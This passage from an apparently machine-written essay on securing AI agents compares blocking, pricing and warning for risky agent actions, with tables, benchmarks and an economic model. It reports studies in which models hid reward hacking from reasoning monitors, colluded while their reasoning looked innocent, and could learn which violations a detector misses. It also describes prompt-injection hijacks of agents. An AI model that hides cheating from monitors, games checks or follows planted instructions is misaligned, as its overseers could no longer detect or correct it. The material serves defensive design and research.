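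Even the adjustable multiplier leaves the two most rewarding shortcuts in place, because the developer allowed two. Setting the allowance to zero would raise λ to 10 in this example and remove all ten shortcuts. A limit on the average number of violations also ignores how bad each one is, unless the cost reflects severity. In practice, training covers only a sample of the situations an agent will meet, and the multiplier no longer operates when the agent is in use. The agent's behavior then depends on what the model learned, so a training limit doesn't guarantee that any particular run will stay within it. Risk budgets kept outside the model continue to apply during use.

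The multiplier also responds only to violations the software detects. If the software misses half of them at random, the agent in the example can take four shortcuts while the software counts two, and λ stops rising. The problem is worse if the model can learn which violations the software misses, because training then rewards the model for choosing those.

### Penalties that hid the shortcuts

Google observed something like this in a training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, for instance by tampering with a test instead of fixing the code. Google analysed a small existing training run to estimate how training pressure affects a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The run didn't contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other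 released model.

According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone who looked for hacks by reading the reasoning would have missed more than a third of them by the end.

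If the 26% increase also applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to about 46. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought the model was improving.

In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about hacks. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway because hacks earned reward.

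OpenAI had reported the same problem in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. It trained a model on coding tasks and deliberately penalised it when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat, as judged by a second model. The trained model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

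Reasoning can be a poor guide to behaviour even without such a penalty. In the pricing experiment, the researchers changed the small model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Depending on the adjustment, the firms gained between 1% and 78% of the possible extra profit from collusion. But a model that read the firms' reasoning always estimated the chance of collusion at between 32% and 34%. None of seven judge models could reliably detect the change.

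The same experiment also tested a warning without training the model. When the researchers hinted at collusion in the prompt and told the model that someone would monitor its thoughts, it colluded more than with the hint alone, though its reasoning looked no more suspicious. This is a single result from a small model, but it is a reason to check what agents do after a warning instead of relying on their explanations.

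These findings matter for trust signals if a developer trains an agent to respond to those signals. A developer who trained Prudentia's instructions into the model, as Kolluri and colleagues suggested, might reward it for finishing tasks with little loss of trust. A label is a better basis for that reward than the agent's reasoning, because code outside the model computes the label and the agent can't change it by rewording its reasoning. But the agent could still learn to prefer tools with missing labels or labels that overstate how trusted they are. In Microsoft's release, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted, so an agent could get a perfect trust score by reading strangers' text through one.

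## When to block, when to charge and when to warn

The argument for putting a price on a risky step is that the agent and the policy checker have different information. The agent has the task in its context, so it should be better at estimating what a step is worth, while the checker has the labels and the developer's rules, so it should be better at estimating how much harm the step could do. If the checker shows the agent a price equal to the expected harm, the agent can weigh that price against the step's value and choose better than either could alone. Each part of this argument fails in some situations, and a block, a warning or a person then has to replace the price.

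### A price equal to the expected harm

Suppose the triage agent is deciding whether to open a public bug report and keep its editing tool afterwards. Let b be the value to the task of reading the report, p the probability that planted text in it leads to harm, and H the loss in that case. The expected harm is pH, so with p = 2% and H = $20,000, the checker shows a charge of $400. The agent opens the report only if b is more than $400. The charge is used only in the agent's decision, and no money changes hands.

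Here are four tasks with invented values. The last three columns give the benefit minus the expected harm.

| Task | b | Always allow | Always block | Charge $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake that Ben has already located | $5 | −$395 | $0 | $0 |
| Speed up a slow function | $100 | −$300 | $0 | $0 |
| Find which file names crash the export | $600 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Find out why the export deletes customers' files | $3,000 | $2,600 | $0 | $2,600 |
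| Total | | $2,105 | $0 | $2,800 |

The charge does best because the agent skips the report when it would add little. But a developer who knew all four tasks in advance could get the same $2,800 by blocking the read in two of them. A charge is an improvement only if the agent knows something about b that the developer couldn't write into a rule.

Sometimes the agent doesn't know b either. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a caterer's email requests. The user mentions an invoice and a few other requests, but the agent can't know the amount or what the requests are until something reads the email, so its estimate of b is a guess.

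The checker's estimate of p is even less reliable, because it depends on how often strangers plant text in bug reports, which they can change at will. If p rose to 20%, the correct charge would be $4,000 and the agent should not open the report in any of the four tasks. A checker that still charged $400 would let two of the reads go ahead.

### Charges don't deter a hijacked agent

If a planted instruction takes over the agent, the agent weighs the charge against the attacker's goal instead of Ben's. An attacker might value a poisoned software release at $100,000, so neither a $400 charge nor the full $20,000 would stop the agent. The attacker also doesn't bear the charge. Planted text can also inflate b, for instance by falsely claiming that one urgent edit will save thousands of customers' files.

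The best reply is to charge early. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, its estimate of b still serves the user, so it can sensibly decide whether the report is worth the risk. After the read, the checker can't tell whose interests the estimate serves and should rely on fixed rules. (APPA's acceptance step is safe at any point, because even a hijacked agent can only use it to give up permissions.)

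In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper for the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock makes a stronger case for enforcement. Instructions can shape a model's behaviour, but they don't limit its access: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Silverlock would rather reduce what the agent can do, so that there is less to judge.

In Silverlock's example, an agent reconciles a company's accounts every night. When it requests a protected settlement report, the software withholds the report until every enforcement point has closed the agent's routes to the payment processor. A note planted in a ledger later leads the agent to try to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor, but the tool layer and the network both block the attempt. The agent can still post a summary to the finance channel, but only in fixed fields without free text. Nobody can restore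 the lost capabilities during the run, so work that needs them has to start as a newly authorised task.

This is a convincing argument against using a signal as the boundary, but not against adding a signal to an existing boundary. In Silverlock's design, the operator declares in advance which capabilities each protected read removes. The software could show the agent this list before the read, so that an agent that already had a question for the processor could ask that question first.

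### What blocking costs

Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will deny harmless actions along with malicious ones. *Trident* measures how many tasks can fail as a result. All 45 tasks in its benchmark, ReplanInject, require reading untrusted text, and in 43 that text determines part of the plan. The table gives results under attack, in per cent, first for GPT-4.1 and then for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CaMeL is a design that writes its whole plan as a program before it reads any data. The figures assume that anyone asked for approval always gives it.

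| System | Response to a failed check | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Block | 9.8 / 8.8 | 0 / 0 |
| FIDES | Block | 5.1 / 3.3 | 0.1 / 0 |
| FIDES | Ask a person | 36.6 / 75.2 | 6.5 / 6.0 |
| Trident | Block some calls, ask a person about others | 54.2 / 64.4 | 4.1 / 3.4 |

In 574 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL's checker denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data. These figures are close to the worst case for blocking, since Trident's developers designed the benchmark around tasks that need such data. They also avoided the newest models, which resist standard injections too well to test a defence.

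No attack succeeded against FIDES or Trident on this benchmark if the person rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Their security therefore depends heavily on how carefully people read the requests. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 production systems they surveyed use runtime approval. Asking an agent to reorganise one module of a program can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

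Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. A controlled study gives better evidence. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

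Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. A classifier is still a model that attackers can mislead. This one still missed 7% of Apollo Research's synthetic attacks after Apollo, a safety company, had helped to strengthen it.

People do give some questions their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. Many of those plan rejections are probably about the approach rather than its safety. Even so, one question about a whole plan seems a better use of a person's attention than fifty about separate commands.

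### A price that falls to zero

The checker can avoid estimating p if it charges the agent by taking away permissions instead of dollars. The agent then loses whatever those permissions would still have been worth to its task, which shrinks towards the end of a run.

The export fix needs edits to three files at trust level 1. Suppose each edit is worth $200. Opening the public bug report lowers the trust level to 0 and stops all further editing. To find the price of opening it, start at the end of the run and work backwards. With k edits left,

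price = value of the remaining edits at level 1 − their value at level 0 = 200k − 0

| Edits left | Price if each edit is useful alone | Price if only the complete fix is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $200 | $600 |
| 2 | $400 | $600 |
| 3 | $600 | $600 |

The remaining risk doesn't fall the same way. After the read, the agent can still email Chloe, and planted text might make it mislead her. If the expected harm is $30, the price is far too high while edits remain and too low once they're done.

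For reads, this mostly works well. The agent has a reason to finish its edits before opening the report, and by then it has little left to do that an attacker could exploit. The approach fails when an agent can take a risky action in exchange for giving up later permissions. If the checker allowed one doubtful email on the condition that the agent send no more afterwards, the agent would lose nothing it needed by sending the last email of every task, whatever that email contained.

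The agent's final answer can also harm the user. In a run by Kolluri and colleagues, the user wanted a password-reset link, and the agent opened the email without asking because all it had left to do was answer. The link came from the service's own address, but the search had also returned a message from an AOL address. A link in that kind of message could have taken the user to a stranger's login page.

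The remedy is to use rules that don't depend on how much work is left. A check on an email's recipients is as strict at the last step as at the first. A budget that several runs share, such as the irreversibility budget, still discourages spending near the end of a run because later runs will need what is left. If an answer draws on untrusted text, the software can warn the user directly.

### Agents that avoid necessary evidence

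If reading lowers an agent's trust level, the agent may guess instead. It could leave the bug report unopened and change whichever line of the export code looks most likely to be wrong. The crash would still be there, even though the agent's trust level stayed high and the checker found no violation.

Prudentia doesn't seem to have this problem. On tasks that require reading untrusted text, Kolluri and colleagues found that it consistently completed more of them than the other agents did when only a few interventions were allowed. But Prudentia can read without losing trust by asking for endorsement. An agent without that option might guess more often.

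Making small amounts of information cheap reduces the temptation to guess. Trident's planner never reads untrusted text, but as in FIDES, it can ask a second model questions with a fixed set of possible answers. An answer costs

log₂(number of possible answers) bits

A yes-or-no question counts as 1 bit, and asking which of three known vendors sent an invoice counts as about 1.58 bits. Longer text counts as 0 bits if the planner passes it on without reading it.

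The charges come out of an influence budget β. A feedback budget σ covers replies about whether a call succeeded or failed. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that any feedback, including a refusal, reveals something to the agent about what is protected. With everything else fixed, an attacker's text can lead the agent into at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible steps. If β is 8 bits and σ is 2 bits, the limit is 1,024 sequences.

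The bit budget limits how many ways an attacker can steer the agent, but not how harmful each one is. The limit was also very loose in practice. A typical run on ReplanInject used 19 to 26 bits for answers, and 19 bits allow more than 500,000 different sequences of answers. The budgets never ran out in these tests, so the protection came from the hidden text, the rules and the person reviewing requests.

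The short answers were usually enough for the task. Trident's developers read 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed text it couldn't see. In 27 others, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. Reading the full text might have prevented some of those mistakes.

### Text planted to disarm an agent

An outsider can also exploit the loss of trust without hijacking the agent. Anyone can post a bug report, and an agent that reads it loses the editing tool. The report doesn't need to contain an instruction, so even a model that resists every injection is vulnerable. Someone could keep the triage agent from fixing any code by posting a new report every hour, which takes almost no effort.

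Labels limit the damage an outsider can do in one way, because trust can't fall below the lowest level. A risk score that adds up over a session gives the outsider more of an allowance to use up.

A system that blocks without warning is just as vulnerable, since the label falls either way. A warning lets the agent decline the read while it still has work to finish. The operating-system rule from the Secure Systems Lab at Stony Brook University goes further and refuses any read that would stop the agent from finishing its work. With either approach, the outsider mainly gets their own report ignored, which is harmless unless the agent starts ignoring honest reports too.

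Separating the work, as APPA does with child runs, is a more complete solution because the run that edits the code never has to read the reports. Trident's separation of planning from reading had a similar benefit. When its developers tested it with GPT-4.1, planted text designed to flood the user with approval requests didn't change the number of requests.

### When limits work better than charges

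Economists have long compared limits with charges. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) considered a planner who wants a firm to supply something, such as cleaner air, and can either order a fixed amount or offer a price for it. The firm knows its own costs best, and only the planner knows the benefits to everyone else. If the planner knew both the costs and the benefits exactly, the two methods would give the same result.

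They differ when the planner is unsure of the firm's costs. For small changes around the planned amount, the advantage of a price over a fixed amount is

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit (this σ is unrelated to Trident's budget). C″ is how fast that cost rises, and B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, which is negative because each further unit adds less. The price is better than the fixed amount if the cost of one more unit rises faster than its benefit falls, and worse if it rises more slowly.

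For an agent, the thing to supply is restraint. The agent knows what restraint costs its task, and the checker knows what harm it prevents. Suppose an agent sends customer records to an outside analysis service. In half of its tasks, the value of one more record starts at 11 points, and in the other half it starts at 9. It falls by 1 point with each record sent, and the developer can't tell the two kinds of task apart. The harm from one more record starts at zero and rises either slowly or steeply. Treating records as divisible, this gives:

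| Rise in harm per record | Best limit | Best charge per record | Records sent with the charge | Average net value with the limit | Average net value with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 8 records | 2 points | 7 or 9 | 40 | 40.4 |
| 4 points | 2 records | 8 points | 1 or 3 | 10 | 8.5 |

When harm rises slowly, the charge does slightly better because the agent can send more records in the tasks where they are worth more. When harm rises steeply, this flexibility makes the results worse. In the higher-value tasks, the charge lets the agent send a third record, which adds 8.5 points of value but 10 points of harm. In the other tasks, it discourages a second record that would add 7.5 points of value and only 6 points of harm.

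Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would get them at the lowest cost, but nobody could be sure how many flights the price would attract, and too few would be a disaster. Weitzman also observed that a price can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than a fixed quantity can.

The analogy works best for things that come in amounts, such as records, money or emails. It is little help with publishing a password, where the first disclosure does nearly all the damage and the only sensible limit is zero. It also assumes a firm that responds to a price by maximising its profit, but in measurements, language models respond to stated costs much less regularly.

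Weitzman's formula can leave out uncertainty about benefits only if it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. Prompt injection breaks this assumption too. The two are closely linked because a hijacked agent insists on an action exactly when the action is most harmful. Weitzman showed that a link in this direction favours fixed amounts. The case for limits is even stronger with agents, because a firm's high costs in his model are real, while the value a hijacked agent places on an action reflects only what the attacker wants.

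Limits and charges can also work together. Weitzman discusses a scheme by Dales in which the government fixes the total amount of pollution and firms trade shares of it. A company could similarly set a hard daily limit on what its agents may spend or send, and use charges to allocate it among tasks.

### Matching the response to the action

Reversibility matters because a person can correct a mistake in a draft but can't take back a leaked secret. Anthropic graded the severity of harm similarly, from 0 for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The classifier in its auto mode is never allowed to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

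The recommendations below follow from these arguments, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Action | Has the agent read untrusted text? | Point in the run | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | No | Early, with consequential actions still to come | Charge: list the actions it would lose and let the agent choose |
| Reading untrusted text | No | Last step, with only the answer left | Allow, and warn the user that the answer draws on untrusted text |
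| Reversible change, such as an edit to a draft | No | Any | Allow, with a warning if it would limit later actions |
| Reversible change | Yes | Any | Human approval, with one review of all the changes before they take effect |
| Irreversible action with a small loss that adds up, such as a minor order | No | Any | Charge, within a fixed total limit |
| Irreversible action with a large possible loss | No | Any, but especially the last step, where losing later permissions costs nothing | Human approval of that exact action |
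| Irreversible action, or sending private data to an outsider | Yes | Any | Block, and require a newly authorised run |
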